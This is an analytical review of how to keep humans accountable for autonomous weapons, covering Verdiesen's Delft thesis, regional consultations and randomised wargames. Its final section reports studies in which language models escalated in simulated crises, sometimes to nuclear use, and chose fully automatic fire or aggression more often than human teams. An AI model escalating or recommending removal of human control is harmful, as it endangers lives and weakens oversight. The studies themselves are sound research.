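Verdiesen and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which an autonomous weapon can leave nobody able or obliged to explain an attack. Suppose a loitering munition has destroyed a truck full of drainpipes. There is a technical gap if nobody can retrieve the information behind its decision. There is a socio-technical gap if the information exists and an expert could interpret it, but the operator lacks the skill or motivation to do so. There is a governance gap if the operator could explain the attack but no institution requires her to. Better software might close the technical gap but not the governance gap.

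A full cell in the grid shows only that an instrument exists. The five-year review fills a cell even though the Dutch government orders it only in some cases, and a legal adviser would fill one whether they had thirty seconds or a day to comment. Verdiesen improved the grid using comments from academic, military and industry experts, but did not formally validate it.

### The Glass Box method

To help fill the gaps, the thesis borrows the "Glass Box" method, which Aler Tubella and colleagues developed for AI systems in general. The method treats the machine as a black box and monitors only its inputs and outputs. This is useful because manufacturers often keep their software secret, and the people responsible for oversight may not understand it.

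The method has two stages. In the interpretation stage, stakeholders turn a value into norms, and the norms into checkable requirements. For example, one norm that serves the value of lawfulness is that a drone must respect airspace restrictions, and a requirement might be that its recorded position never falls inside a certain zone. In the observation stage, people or software check each requirement, then work back to the norms and the value. If the drone stayed out of the zone, that counts as respecting the restriction, which counts towards lawfulness in this context. The stakeholders have to repeat the interpretation stage whenever the context changes. Verdiesen adds a review stage, in which a forum examines any violations and passes on lessons for the next mission.

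The advantage is that people can dispute each step. For example, a critic may accept that lawfulness matters but argue that staying out of one zone is a poor test of it.

### One drone mission through the grid

The thesis applies the method to an autonomous drone that gathers intelligence before soldiers clear a road. The drone is unarmed because some of the researchers were not comfortable working on an autonomous weapon.

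Before the flight, the governance cell should contain the values. The thesis skips these and takes three norms from existing Dutch military rules: the drone must stay inside its area of operations, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid an area where an enemy threatens its electronics. These norms belong in the socio-technical cell. The technical cell contains the requirements that follow from them, such as the ability to plot a route with GPS.

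For the flight, the governance cell contains the coordinates of the three areas, so that someone can check the route against them. The socio-technical cell is the black box. The technical cell contains the check itself, but staff do it by hand after the drone lands, because the thesis assumes that nobody can communicate with the drone in the air. The method was supposed to help with the lack of oversight during deployment, but in this example it only makes the later inspection more orderly.

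After the flight, the technical cell contains the route the drone flew, the socio-technical cell contains the actor whose conduct is under review, and the governance cell contains the forum, in this case the mission debrief. Verdiesen names the drone as the actor, but a drone can't explain itself or suffer consequences. Accountability would therefore require a person in the socio-technical cell, such as the officer who approved the flight. The debrief would also need the power to judge that officer.

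The check also has a practical weakness, because an enemy who can interfere with GPS may cause the drone to record a false position. This is most likely to happen in the area the drone was supposed to avoid.

Verdiesen also built a computer simulation of the paperwork around this flight. It uses coloured Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens carrying data move between states as events occur. The planning part checks for a map and suitable weather, and loops back to request a map if it is missing. It then checks for the three areas and calculates a route. Someone must approve the mission before the process requests a drone. The review part compares the flight with the norms and the planned route, and records any deviation in a debrief report.

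She based the model on conversations with Dutch defence specialists and an American manual for unmanned aircraft. The model shows that the procedure can be written down with a definite place for every check. She did not have time to validate it, but she proposed two ways to do so. Software could explore every state the model can reach, which might reveal problems such as a sequence of steps that launches a drone without approval. Alternatively, an independent researcher could ask drone specialists whether the model matches their real procedures. Neither method would reveal whether a tired planner marks the weather check as done without checking the weather. Finding that out requires observing people, as do the measures of control that the Dutch research organisation TNO uses.

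### When an average hides a person

A second example in the thesis shows what a review could catch. An armed drone identifies three people as members of an opposing group with 99 per cent confidence and attacks. The later review finds that the software's confidence was 100 per cent for two of them but only 97 per cent for the third. An outside audit committee discovers that the requirement applied the 99 per cent threshold to the group's average. The developer then has to correct the requirement, and a committee reviews the weapon's legality before anyone deploys it again. Few countries have a formal procedure for such reviews, and Verdiesen recommends an international standard.

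The flaw gets worse as the group grows. With ten people, the average would still be 99 per cent if the software's confidence were 100 per cent for nine of them and only 90 per cent for the tenth.

Applying the threshold to each person would fix this, but stakeholders would still have to decide whether it should protect each individual to a fixed standard or limit the chance that anyone in a strike is misidentified. If the scores are true probabilities and the errors are independent, three people at 99 per cent each would pass this stricter test, but the chance of misidentifying at least one of them would be about 3 per cent, the same as in the strike that failed it.

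### The value deliberation study

To find out what stakeholders value, Verdiesen used a value deliberation process that Pigmans had developed in 2020. It has eight steps:

1. Formulate the options.
2. Give arguments for and against each one.
3. Rank the options.
4. Name the values at stake in each.
5. Discuss those values.
6. Rank the options again.
7. Compare and discuss the rankings.
8. Evaluate the process.

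The pandemic forced the study online. The researchers wrote the options themselves, and participants received a questionnaire covering steps 2 and 3 three days before a group discussion. In the scenario, an armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of improvised bombs. It flies autonomously, carries missiles and can recognise faces, weapons and explosives. It detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. Participants ranked six options:

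- A: The drone recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers, warns them and does nothing more.
- B: It recognises the weapons and asks for permission to attack.
- C: It recognises the weapons and attacks automatically.
- D: It also identifies all three people behind the rock as members of an opposing group, with 99 per cent confidence, and attacks automatically.
- E: It makes the same identification, shares it with the commander and asks for permission to attack.
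- F: None of the options is acceptable.

A pilot with eight researchers produced no usable results, because the team could not link each person's two questionnaires. The team invited 33 experts to the main study, and 14 took part, six in one session and eight in another. Two participants' answers were unusable, because one had not completed the first questionnaire in time and the other finished the second before the discussion. The remaining twelve were apparently four researchers, three people from the Dutch defence ministry, two policymakers, two people from industry and one from a non-governmental organisation. Five of the 14 had seen war or been in a conflict zone.

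The first ranking, from most to least acceptable, was A, B, E, C, D, F. After the discussion, only the two automatic attacks, C and D, swapped places. Some participants said they had deliberately changed their order, but most said they had not or had not meant to. Verdiesen infers that some changed their minds unconsciously.

The results that stayed the same are more informative. In both rounds, the panel ranked every option in which a person decided whether to attack above the two in which no person did. It also preferred B to E, so facial recognition did not make a request for permission more acceptable. By the second round, facial recognition had made an automatic attack more acceptable, perhaps because it was the only extra check available.

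The discussion explains some of the disagreement. Military participants thought the 99 per cent figure made the drone more reliable, but an expert in computer vision found it too uncertain and hard to interpret. Another participant disliked the facial recognition because of its effect on privacy. Participants often chose safety, proportionality, accountability and predictability from a list of 16 values. They also pointed out that the list lacked distinction and precaution, two of the main legal tests for an attack.

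### How the Borda count works

The study combined individual rankings with a Borda count, which adds up the positions that voters give each option. In the version used here, the lowest total wins. Suppose five people rank three options for the drone:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Ask | Warn | Attack |
| Two people | Warn | Attack | Ask |

"Ask" gets three first places and two third places, so its total is 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9. "Warn" gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and "Attack" gets 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13. "Warn" wins with the lowest total, although three of the five people rank "Ask" first. This method favors options that few people strongly dislike, so it may suit a group looking for common ground.

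The result can also depend on an option that nobody would choose. If the organiser removes "Attack", "Ask" gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and "Warn" still gets 8, so "Ask" wins with the lower total. Whoever writes the list of options therefore has some influence over the result, and in the Delft study the researchers wrote it.

With twelve voters, changing one or two ballots can reverse the order of two neighbouring options. If every voter ranks C and D fourth and fifth, in either order, and seven prefer C, then C's total is 7 × 4 + 5 × 5 = 53 and D's is 55, so C, with the lower total, is ahead. If two of those seven swap the options, the totals reverse. A single voter can also reverse a two-point lead for C by swapping C in third place with D in fifth, which puts D ahead by two.

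Such a reversal can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose all twelve rank C and D next to each other but have no real preference between them, and each tosses a coin in each round to decide which goes first. The group order would then reverse about 30 per cent of the time.

The form's layout may also matter. The study's questionnaire prints the options for ranking in the order A, B, E, D, C, F, the same order as the second result. If participants saw this order on screen, anyone who submitted the list unchanged voted for that result.

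### The reply on small samples

Verdiesen defends the sample by appealing to "information power", the idea that a qualitative study needs fewer participants the more relevant information each one has. Her question was narrow, the participants knew the subject well, the discussion was good and there was only one scenario. She decided against extra sessions because she thought laypeople would not add useful qualitative data. Instead, she asked four outside experts to comment on the results. Two replied, and both said they could use the results in their work.

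This is a good defence of the study as a search for reasons. One computer vision expert is enough to establish that a specialist may distrust a confidence score that reassures soldiers, and a hundred more participants might add little to that point. But the defence is weak for the thesis's further conclusion that discussing values changes what people find acceptable. That is a causal claim, and the study had no comparison group that ranked the options twice without the discussion in between. Two outside experts judged whether the results were useful, but their judgement doesn't show that the discussion caused the change.

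The decision to leave out laypeople is also debatable. Villagers who live beside the road may know little about computer vision, but they have a stake in whether the drone mistakes a farmer for a fighter, and they might name values that the experts missed.

Verdiesen also acknowledges that the process, which is meant to create mutual understanding, is unlikely to do so on the arguments for and against using autonomous weapons, because views are so polarised. It can still expose people to a more balanced discussion than they would find in one-sided papers and blogs.

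### Consultation across five regions

Governments can also consult a much wider group. In 2025, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands worked with local partners to hold five regional consultations, which UNIDIR facilitated. They took place in Seoul in May, Geneva and Islamabad in June, Nairobi in August and New York in December, ahead of an international summit on responsible military AI in February 2026. States discussed their policies in plenary and small groups. People from industry, universities and civil society joined them for a tabletop exercise on buying AI, using it and responding to incidents, and also had their own sessions.

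Afina attended all five regional consultations and summarises them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. States in every region wanted military AI to comply with international law, but their concerns differed. Many African states focused on armed groups acquiring the technology, while some states in West Asia and the Middle East were deeply concerned about AI and nuclear weapons. Several states, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, objected to describing greater lethality as an "opportunity" of responsible AI, whereas participants elsewhere listed the integration of AI into weapons among its potential benefits.

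States also differed over human oversight. Most state representatives from West Asia and the Middle East called for a "human-centric" approach, but states had different ideas of what the human element was, and many were still trying to define it. A few wanted to acknowledge links between decision-support systems and the UN talks on autonomous weapons, while others strongly opposed blurring the two subjects. Some states stressed monitoring and clear command structures as conditions for accountability, and one had set up a unit in its armed forces to check that military AI complies with the law of war.

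The consultations also identified duties for sellers. Most of the states expected to buy military AI from abroad. They wanted sellers to pass on knowledge during and after the sale, and worried about training data that did not reflect local conditions. None of the Dutch instruments in the "before" column deals with either problem. A country that buys a targeting system would need to add the seller's duties to its grid. Otherwise, if a strike goes wrong, it might discover that only a foreign company can explain the software's output.

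Consulting widely has drawbacks, however. Afina often attributes a view to "a number of" states, so it is hard to tell whether three or thirty held it. Delegates may also present their government's position and keep their doubts to themselves. The Delft panel was tiny, but its members all judged the same drone and the same rock, which exposed a disagreement about one number. A consultation is more likely to find concerns that a small panel would never think to discuss, but a grid shows more clearly who has a duty to deal with them.

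Like the tabletop exercises, these methods can't show how people act under fire. The panel ranked "ask for permission" second, but its members didn't have to answer such a request while someone was aiming at soldiers 300 metres away.

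## Randomised wargames with national security experts

In a randomised wargame, researchers run the same game with many teams and change one detail for a randomly chosen half of them. The other half is the comparison group that the Dutch drone study lacked.

American researchers have used randomised wargames to study senior officials rather than operators. The players decide whether a weapon may fire without human approval, or how to respond to a rival whose forces rely on AI. Officials make these decisions before operators begin work, and the decisions determine how much operators can do.

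### How a wargame becomes an experiment

If one team of officials refuses to switch on an autonomous weapon, the reason may be the weapon's poor test results, or it may be one persuasive general. To separate the two, a designer needs four things:

- Many teams, so that one general cannot decide the result.
- One scenario, with the same briefing and the same enemy moves for everyone.
- Random assignment of the treatment, as in a laboratory experiment.
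- A fixed menu of actions. Two teams that write "show resolve but leave a way out" may mean different things, whereas researchers can count how many teams tick "hold fire unless fired upon".

*Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) argues for using such games in research. Some events are so rare, or leave so little evidence, that researchers cannot study them by collecting real cases. For example, no two countries have yet fought a war in which both sides' fleets fired autonomously. A game can produce dozens of artificial cases. The paper also stresses ecological validity, which is how closely a study's setting resembles the setting it is meant to represent. Players in a wargame have different roles and incomplete information, and they have to argue their way to a joint recommendation, as real officials do, whereas a survey respondent reads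 a paragraph alone and ticks a box.

Many professional wargamers object that standardisation removes what makes games informative. They think the best games put realism first and let players do things the designer never thought of. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) describes wargaming communities as guild-like and often resistant to social science methods. But the wargamers' objection has some merit. In a free game, an adviser might secretly offer the other side a deal, and the opposing player might accept it, leak it or pretend not to understand. In a scripted game, the organisers write the enemy's response in advance and it stays the same whatever the players do, so players can never discover that their own move provoked the enemy.

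George Mason University adapted the scripted Stanford game described below for a single event in December 2023. In this version, the Chinese side responded to each move with economic, cyber and military measures, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024). Players therefore had to deal with the consequences of their choices, which the script had left out, but the event had no comparison group.

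A script is a poor way to find out how a crisis would unfold over several weeks. The objection matters much less if researchers want to know what a team recommends when it first hears about a new weapon, because the enemy has not yet had a chance to react.

### A new weapon near Taiwan

Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran a game of this kind between August 2023 and November 2024. Its archive lists the game as Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas's *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*. The players came from government, the armed forces, industry and universities.

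The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), sets the game in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has rehearsed an invasion, and an American aircraft carrier and its escorts have arrived in the area. China's maritime militia, a force of fishing vessels that works for the state, is manoeuvring dangerously close to the American ships and has fired on an American helicopter without hitting anyone. The American crews have too much to do, and their existing defences cannot respond quickly enough.

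In the scenario, the commander of a carrier group asks for permission to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of all his ships, distinguishes friend from foe and decides which targets to shoot first. The system has passed its official tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person. Only the president can authorise it, and he wants advice. Players take the roles of the regional military commander and five senior officials, such as the deputy secretary of defence. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

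According to the briefing, full autonomy makes the system 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat because it can engage targets faster. Players therefore know roughly how much effectiveness they would lose by keeping a human in the loop, but the briefing gives no figure for how many mistaken attacks a human would prevent.

Chance decided which of four versions of the system each team heard about. In tests, it had assessed threats correctly either 70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent of the time. Its crew had either basic training, mostly on computers, or extensive training under stress in conditions close to the real ones. Each team then ticked as many as it liked of seven orders, which ranged from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. Three of the orders concerned who controls the weapons:

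- The AI chooses the target and fires.
- The AI chooses the target and a human decides whether to fire.
- A human does both.

The menu had no separate option for a human on the loop, so the game could not distinguish that arrangement from a human off the loop.

In the second move, the teams learned that the president had put the system on fully automatic fire, whatever they had advised. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer linked to the system had opened fire on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The teams were then randomly split between two versions of China's response. Half faced a China that wanted to change the status quo. It claimed the seas around Taiwan as its own internal waters, and American intelligence reported a secret speech in which Xi Jinping said the time was ripe for reunification. In the other version, China condemned the attack and announced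 military exercises, but it called for calm and its boats withdrew. Teams chose their response from a second menu, which included diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and invasion.

### What the Stanford teams did

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) first reported results for 107 players in 21 teams. China's posture affected the teams' choices, but crew training did not. The weapon's accuracy seemed to have some influence, but the difference could have been due to chance. In an extended version of the paper, with 214 players in 48 teams, the apparent effect of accuracy disappeared. China's posture still affected the teams' choices, and training still had no detectable effect.

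The Hoover Institution promised players it would publish any results in an outlet open to the public. So far the human results seem to have appeared only in this study, as a baseline for language models that played the same game. The study reports whether each treatment affected the human teams, but not by how much. The researchers have posted their data online, except for information that would invade players' privacy, so someone else could probably calculate the effect sizes.

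In the study, teams that took aggressive actions in the first move had a 94 per cent chance of doing so again in the second, while teams that took de-escalatory actions had a 65 per cent chance of repeating them. The people on a team therefore seem to matter a good deal, which makes the effect of any treatment harder to detect.

These percentages don't measure support for human oversight. Lamparth and colleagues classified each action as aggressive or de-escalatory, and they acknowledge that the classification is subjective. They counted both "human decides target/human decides firing" and fully automatic fire as aggressive, so a team that insisted on keeping a person in charge of every shot would be rated as aggressive as one that handed every shot to the AI.

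### What 48 teams can detect

A study that finds no effect is informative only if it would probably have found one. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and aim for 80 per cent power. For an action that about half the teams choose, the smallest gap between two groups that meets both standards is roughly:

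gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

Here n is the number of teams in each group. The 2.8 is 1.96, from the 5 per cent risk, plus 0.84, from the 80 per cent power. The two 0.5s are the shares of teams that do and do not choose the action.

If the 48 Stanford teams split evenly, n is 24, the square root is 0.144 and the gap is 0.40, or 40 percentage points. So if 30 per cent of teams would let the less accurate weapon fire by itself, about 70 per cent would have to allow it for the more accurate weapon before the study was likely to detect a difference. The required gap is only a little smaller for unpopular actions. If only 5 per cent of one group chose an action, the study could probably detect a gap of about 32 points.

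The table shows how slowly a study's sensitivity improves with its size. It assumes the average Stanford team of four or five people.

| Teams in each group | Players in total | Smallest gap the study would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 11 (first Stanford results) | 107 | 61 points |
| 24 (extended results) | 214 | 40 points |
| 98 | About 870 | 20 points |
| 392 | About 3,500 | 10 points |

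A 20-point effect would matter a great deal to a government. For example, 40 per cent of advisory groups might recommend automatic fire with a poor weapon and 60 per cent with a good one. A game with 48 teams would detect an effect of this size only about 28 per cent of the time. Even if exactly half the teams in each group had chosen automatic fire, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from −28 to +28 percentage points.

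The sample size is 48 teams, not 214 players, because each team gives one answer. Team members have also spent the session persuading each other, so their views are not independent. Counting players instead would understate the detectable gap, putting it at about 19 points.

The study is weakest at testing whether good training makes up for an inaccurate weapon, which matters directly for oversight. A well-trained crew might catch the errors of an inaccurate system but add little to an accurate one. Testing this requires comparing the effect of training in teams with the low-accuracy system with its effect in teams with the high-accuracy system. With about 12 teams in each of the four combinations of training and accuracy, the two effects would have to differ by around 81 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and few effects in social science are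 nearly that large.

Small samples are common in wargaming. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had not adequately quantified statistical significance, accounted for errors and biases, or run enough control games. They attribute this to limited resources rather than carelessness. Players' backgrounds differ, their mood and alertness change from day to day, and a game encourages them to act when real officials might wait. League and Dawson think that even a well-funded programme with human players could not run enough games to account for these factors.

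### Three explanations for the null result

The effect of China's posture shows that the Stanford teams read their briefings and responded to them. However, that treatment changed the whole political situation, from boats going home to a claim over Taiwan's waters and airspace, while the accuracy and training treatments changed only a few lines about equipment. The posture result therefore doesn't show that the game can detect the effect of a smaller change.

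The result counts against the theory that accuracy largely determines whether officials delegate. If most teams had trusted the accurate system to fire by itself and few had trusted the less accurate one, 48 teams would probably have been enough to show the difference. If accuracy does have little effect, there are at least three possible reasons, some much more favourable to the officials than others.

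One possible explanation is that neither weapon was accurate enough. In 200 encounters between the American ships and Chinese boats or aircraft, a system with 70 to 85 per cent accuracy would misjudge 30 to 60, and one with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy would misjudge two to ten. Some of these errors would be missed threats, but a single unjustified attack could start a war. Officials who did this calculation might sensibly reject automatic fire with either system.

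Alternatively, players may pay little attention to reliability when they badly want a weapon to work. Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes an earlier wargame in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a new cyber weapon for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. The organisers told them the scope and duration of its effects were uncertain. Players ignored the uncertainty because the weapon seemed to offer a way out of the crisis, and this made them more likely to strike first at nuclear arsenals. Players who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most prone to do so. If something similar happened in the Taiwan game, the null result would be a sign of poor judgement.

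Nearly everyone may also have made up their mind about autonomous fire before reading the test results. A treatment cannot reduce the number of teams that choose automatic fire if almost none would choose it anyway. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) suggests this can happen. It describes a version of the game played in autumn 2025, in which participants, including congressional staff and China specialists, advised the Chinese president. Their system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group kept a human in the loop, and none changed its mind as the crisis got worse. Keating is a journalist who took part, and his account contains no statistics. No statistics seem to have been published yet from any randomised wargame on military AI from 2025 or 2026.

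Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from the boxes players ticked, but they might be able to from the players' discussions. They could check whether teams mentioned the accuracy figure, estimated the number of errors, or changed their minds because of the figure. They could also ask players afterwards to recall it. If half have forgotten it, the results mostly reflect their memory. Randomised games therefore still need the debrief that traditional wargamers value.

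### When the script overrules the players

The accident in the Stanford script happens whatever the players advise. In Keating's session, the groups insisted that a person approve each shot, but the system still malfunctioned and fired on an American ship. Because the accident was scripted, it is not evidence that keeping a human in the loop is useless, though a player could easily draw that conclusion.

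A designer could make the players' choice matter, for example by giving automatic fire a 40 per cent chance of causing an accident and human approval a 10 per cent chance. But nobody has reliable figures for a weapon that does not exist. Different odds would also spoil the second half of the experiment, because teams that chose automatic fire would be more likely to face an accident and may have been more aggressive to begin with. If they then responded aggressively to China, researchers could not tell whether the accident or their existing aggressiveness caused it. Overruling every team's choice gives them all the same crisis and keeps the comparison of China's two postures fair.

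The fixed accident would allow researchers to test views on accountability, which the existing treatments do not test. They could tell half the teams that a sailor had approved the fatal shot and the other half that the system had fired alone, then ask both whom they would hold responsible and whether they would apologise to China.

### A rival with unknown AI

The Stanford players decided how far to trust their own side's AI, whereas CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports an experiment from early 2023 about the other side's AI. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised the fictional country Green, which had promised to defend its small ally Orange against Purple. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons.

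CSIS used a "1.5-sided" design, in which the players face an opponent whose moves the organisers fix in advance. The opponent, Purple, escalated in each of the three rounds, whatever Green did. It began with a crisis over disputed waters, then fired missiles at bases in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers, and finally attacked Green itself, including the radars and satellites that would warn of a nuclear attack. The players did not know that Purple's moves were scripted.

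CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups, which met in separate rooms. Both received the same information about the crisis and the military balance, but only one received an intelligence estimate of how much AI Purple used. The other knew that Purple had AI but not what role it played in Purple's decisions. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure at six levels of severity. Later, players chose military responses, picked which part of Purple's military network to attack, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation from one to six.

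Most comparisons between the groups showed no statistically significant difference, including those of the types of response, their severity, the parts of the network that players attacked, and the nuclear risk they perceived in the second and third rounds. The exception was the conventional military response in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes, while those who did not chose harsher ones, which they explained as "escalating to de-escalate", a hard blow meant to end the fighting early.

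The formula used for the Stanford game gives a detectable gap of about 52 points for 29 people in two groups. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the players as 29 independent cases, when they made their individual choices after talking to the others in their room. If one admiral persuades six colleagues that Purple is bluffing, their seven answers contain little more information than his alone.

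Statisticians correct for similar answers within a room using a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people in a room and r measures the similarity from zero to one. With four rooms of about seven people and a modest r of 0.2, the design effect is 2.2, so the 29 players provide about as much information as 13 independent players. The study would then be likely to detect only gaps of about 77 points or more.

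Small numbers also weaken the one positive finding. If knowledge of Purple's AI makes no difference and the tests are independent, six comparisons, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one. The harsher response may still be real. Uncertainty about an opponent's strength is a familiar cause of escalation, and the players gave a coherent reason for their actions. Another team would need to repeat the game before anyone relied on the result.

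CSIS draws a much broader conclusion from the null results, that "AI/ML does not pose risks on its own". Even a larger sample would not have justified this, because Purple had AI in both versions of the game and only how much the players knew about it varied. Some players would have to face a rival without AI to test whether AI itself makes a crisis more dangerous. CSIS proposes adding such a group in future, along with more players and more people from outside the United States.

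The CSIS game also provides little evidence about whether leaders would keep control of their own systems. Players who knew about Purple's AI talked mostly about the human leaders they expected to be in charge there and looked for ways to send them clear messages. CSIS considers it unlikely that any senior leader would hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. That may be right, but the experiment did not test it, because Purple's leaders existed only in the written scenario and Green's players did not face that choice.

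### RAND's games with robotic vehicles

An earlier pair of games from RAND instead left the players free to adapt. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) changed the rules of a commercial board game to include robotic combat vehicles. An American company (roughly a hundred or more soldiers) fought a Russian force. Some robotic vehicles had a remote operator and others were fully autonomous. The rules also covered countermeasures such as jamming.

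Participants played one game without the new technology and one with it. The remotely operated vehicles had clear weaknesses, which the enemy could exploit more easily than those of autonomous or crewed vehicles. Players used robotic vehicles for armed reconnaissance and often as bait. As they discussed what the machines could and could not do, they changed how they used them.

RAND used the word "experiment" in the everyday sense of trying something out. It ran only one game of each type, so it could not separate the effect of the technology from the luck of the dice or from what players had learned between the games. The remote vehicles' weakness also depends on the rules, since the designers decided how much damage jamming would do. Tarraf and colleagues recommend such games mainly to help soldiers and engineers work out realistic requirements for new equipment.

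For the study of oversight, the games are most useful as a source of hypotheses. In these games, having a person operate a vehicle remotely was a military handicap. Commanders who keep losing such vehicles will be tempted to let the next ones fight autonomously, whatever their government has promised about human control. Players in the Stanford game could not experience this growing pressure, because they made only one recommendation about the weapon and never saw a ship sink because of human delay.

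A randomised game could test whether jamming tempts commanders to switch to autonomous fire. Every team would start with a human approving each shot and could switch to autonomous fire after any turn. Half the teams would have a reliable radio link, and half would have one that the enemy often jams. If jamming led most commanders to give up human approval, even 24 teams in each group might be enough to detect the effect.

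## Wargames played or judged by language models

The Stanford researchers would have needed about 870 players to detect a 20-point effect reliably, and few organisers could recruit that many officials. A language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, can play the same game hundreds of times in a few hours. Some researchers therefore use models as players, umpires or both.

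Researchers can use these games to study how officials would oversee a weapon, with models standing in for the officials, or to study what a model would recommend to a commander who asks it for advice. The first use requires the models to behave as officials do. The second requires only that a model's advice in the game resemble the advice it would give at a real headquarters. If two models start a nuclear war in a game, that is a reason to worry about their advice, but it is not evidence of what presidents would do.

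### RAND's games and moral restraint

Attempts to take people out of wargames began long before language models. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), John Emery studies the political-military games that RAND ran in the 1950s and argues that removing human players also removed moral restraint. According to *Human vs. Machine*, which summarises his history, early American efforts to replace players with computer models made play more "rational" but also increased the use of nuclear weapons. The assumed explanation is that computers have no moral values or empathy.

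Players may also hide their moral reasons. A player who can't bring himself to destroy a city may tell the umpire that the strike would be bad strategy. If a programmer turns that player's stated reasons into rules, the rules will include the strategic objection but not the horror behind it.

The historical comparison is suggestive, but nobody randomly assigned people and computers to otherwise identical games. Anyone who replaces a player with a program must also specify what the program should try to achieve. If it gains points for territory and loses none for using a nuclear weapon, the scoring alone could explain why it uses one. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a broader concern that Brewer and Blair raised in 1979, that computer simulations of crisis decisions may mislead policymakers because they can't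 capture the complexity of real decisions.

Emery's argument is harder to apply to language models, because their training text is full of people's moral arguments. A model that repeats those arguments may or may not show the restraint that goes with them.

### Simulated players in the Stanford game

The Stanford team gave its Taiwan game to three of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and compared their choices with those of the human teams. In each game, one model received the briefing and a description of six players, wrote their whole discussion, and then chose the team's actions. The players' ages, professions and experience came from surveys of the real participants. Each model played 80 games, simulating ten teams for each of the eight combinations of weapon accuracy, crew training and Chinese posture.

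GPT-3.5 matched the human frequencies on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. OpenAI long ago replaced all three with newer models, so these counts are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The researchers' test method and the pitfalls they found are still useful.

The word "match" can mislead, because here it means only that the difference was not statistically significant. Suppose 30 per cent of human teams and 50 per cent of simulated teams choose an action. With 48 human and 80 simulated teams, the test would fail to detect that difference about a third of the time, and the action would count as a match.

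Counting all actions equally can also hide differences in the most important ones. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to set the AI weapon to fully automatic. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose more often than the human teams to let the AI select the target and have a person decide whether to fire. A researcher who used these two models as substitutes for officials would have overestimated officials' support for keeping a human in the loop. The models may simply have repeated a formula common in official documents.

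Small changes to the briefing also had large effects. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which put avoiding escalation last, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often and used the automatic weapon more. GPT-4 became less likely to order its forces to hold fire, but did not attack more.

The simulated discussions were worse than the choices. Players made short statements, rarely disagreed and mostly ignored what others had said, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". This pattern persisted even when the instructions stressed that players must reach agreement through discussion. It is a serious flaw in a study of oversight, because part of a legal adviser's job is to tell the commander when he is wrong. Longer simulated discussions also made players less likely to choose passive options, such as not using the AI weapon at all.

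The players' invented backgrounds had no detectable effect on the teams' actions. The researchers then described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in some games and as an aggressive sociopath in others, and still found no significant difference in the actions. A study that relied on these models would therefore have found that who is in charge doesn't affect what a team does.

The models were also less likely than people to stay restrained. Among teams that de-escalated in the first move, human teams had a 65 per cent chance of turning aggressive in the second, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-4o's teams.

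Some of these faults probably come from the set-up, since one model wrote all six parts. *Human vs. Machine* suggests that simulating each player separately might help, and that more capable models should hold better discussions. But Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would fail to capture how weird people are. Oversight may depend on unusual people. If one officer in fifty would stop a strike because the truck looks like her uncle's, a model of the typical officer would still approve it every time.

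A contest between people and machines would not show whether models play like people either, because it measures who wins, and a model could win by playing differently. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a US Marine Corps tournament of this kind.

Researchers need human results to check the simulated ones. Results from 48 human teams could not show whether good training makes up for an inaccurate weapon. If a thousand simulated teams gave a clear answer, researchers could not use those human results to check it. Models may still be useful for rehearsals, where a designer looks for ambiguous orders or loopholes before the human players arrive.

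### Models as advisers in a crisis

Research on language models as decision-makers in wargames grew quickly after Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They tested five models in games where models controlled eight nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that arms races developed in these games even from neutral starting conditions. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the most escalatory model was the only one that had not been trained on human feedback, a stage in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Escalation may therefore depend partly on how a developer handles the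 final stages of training.

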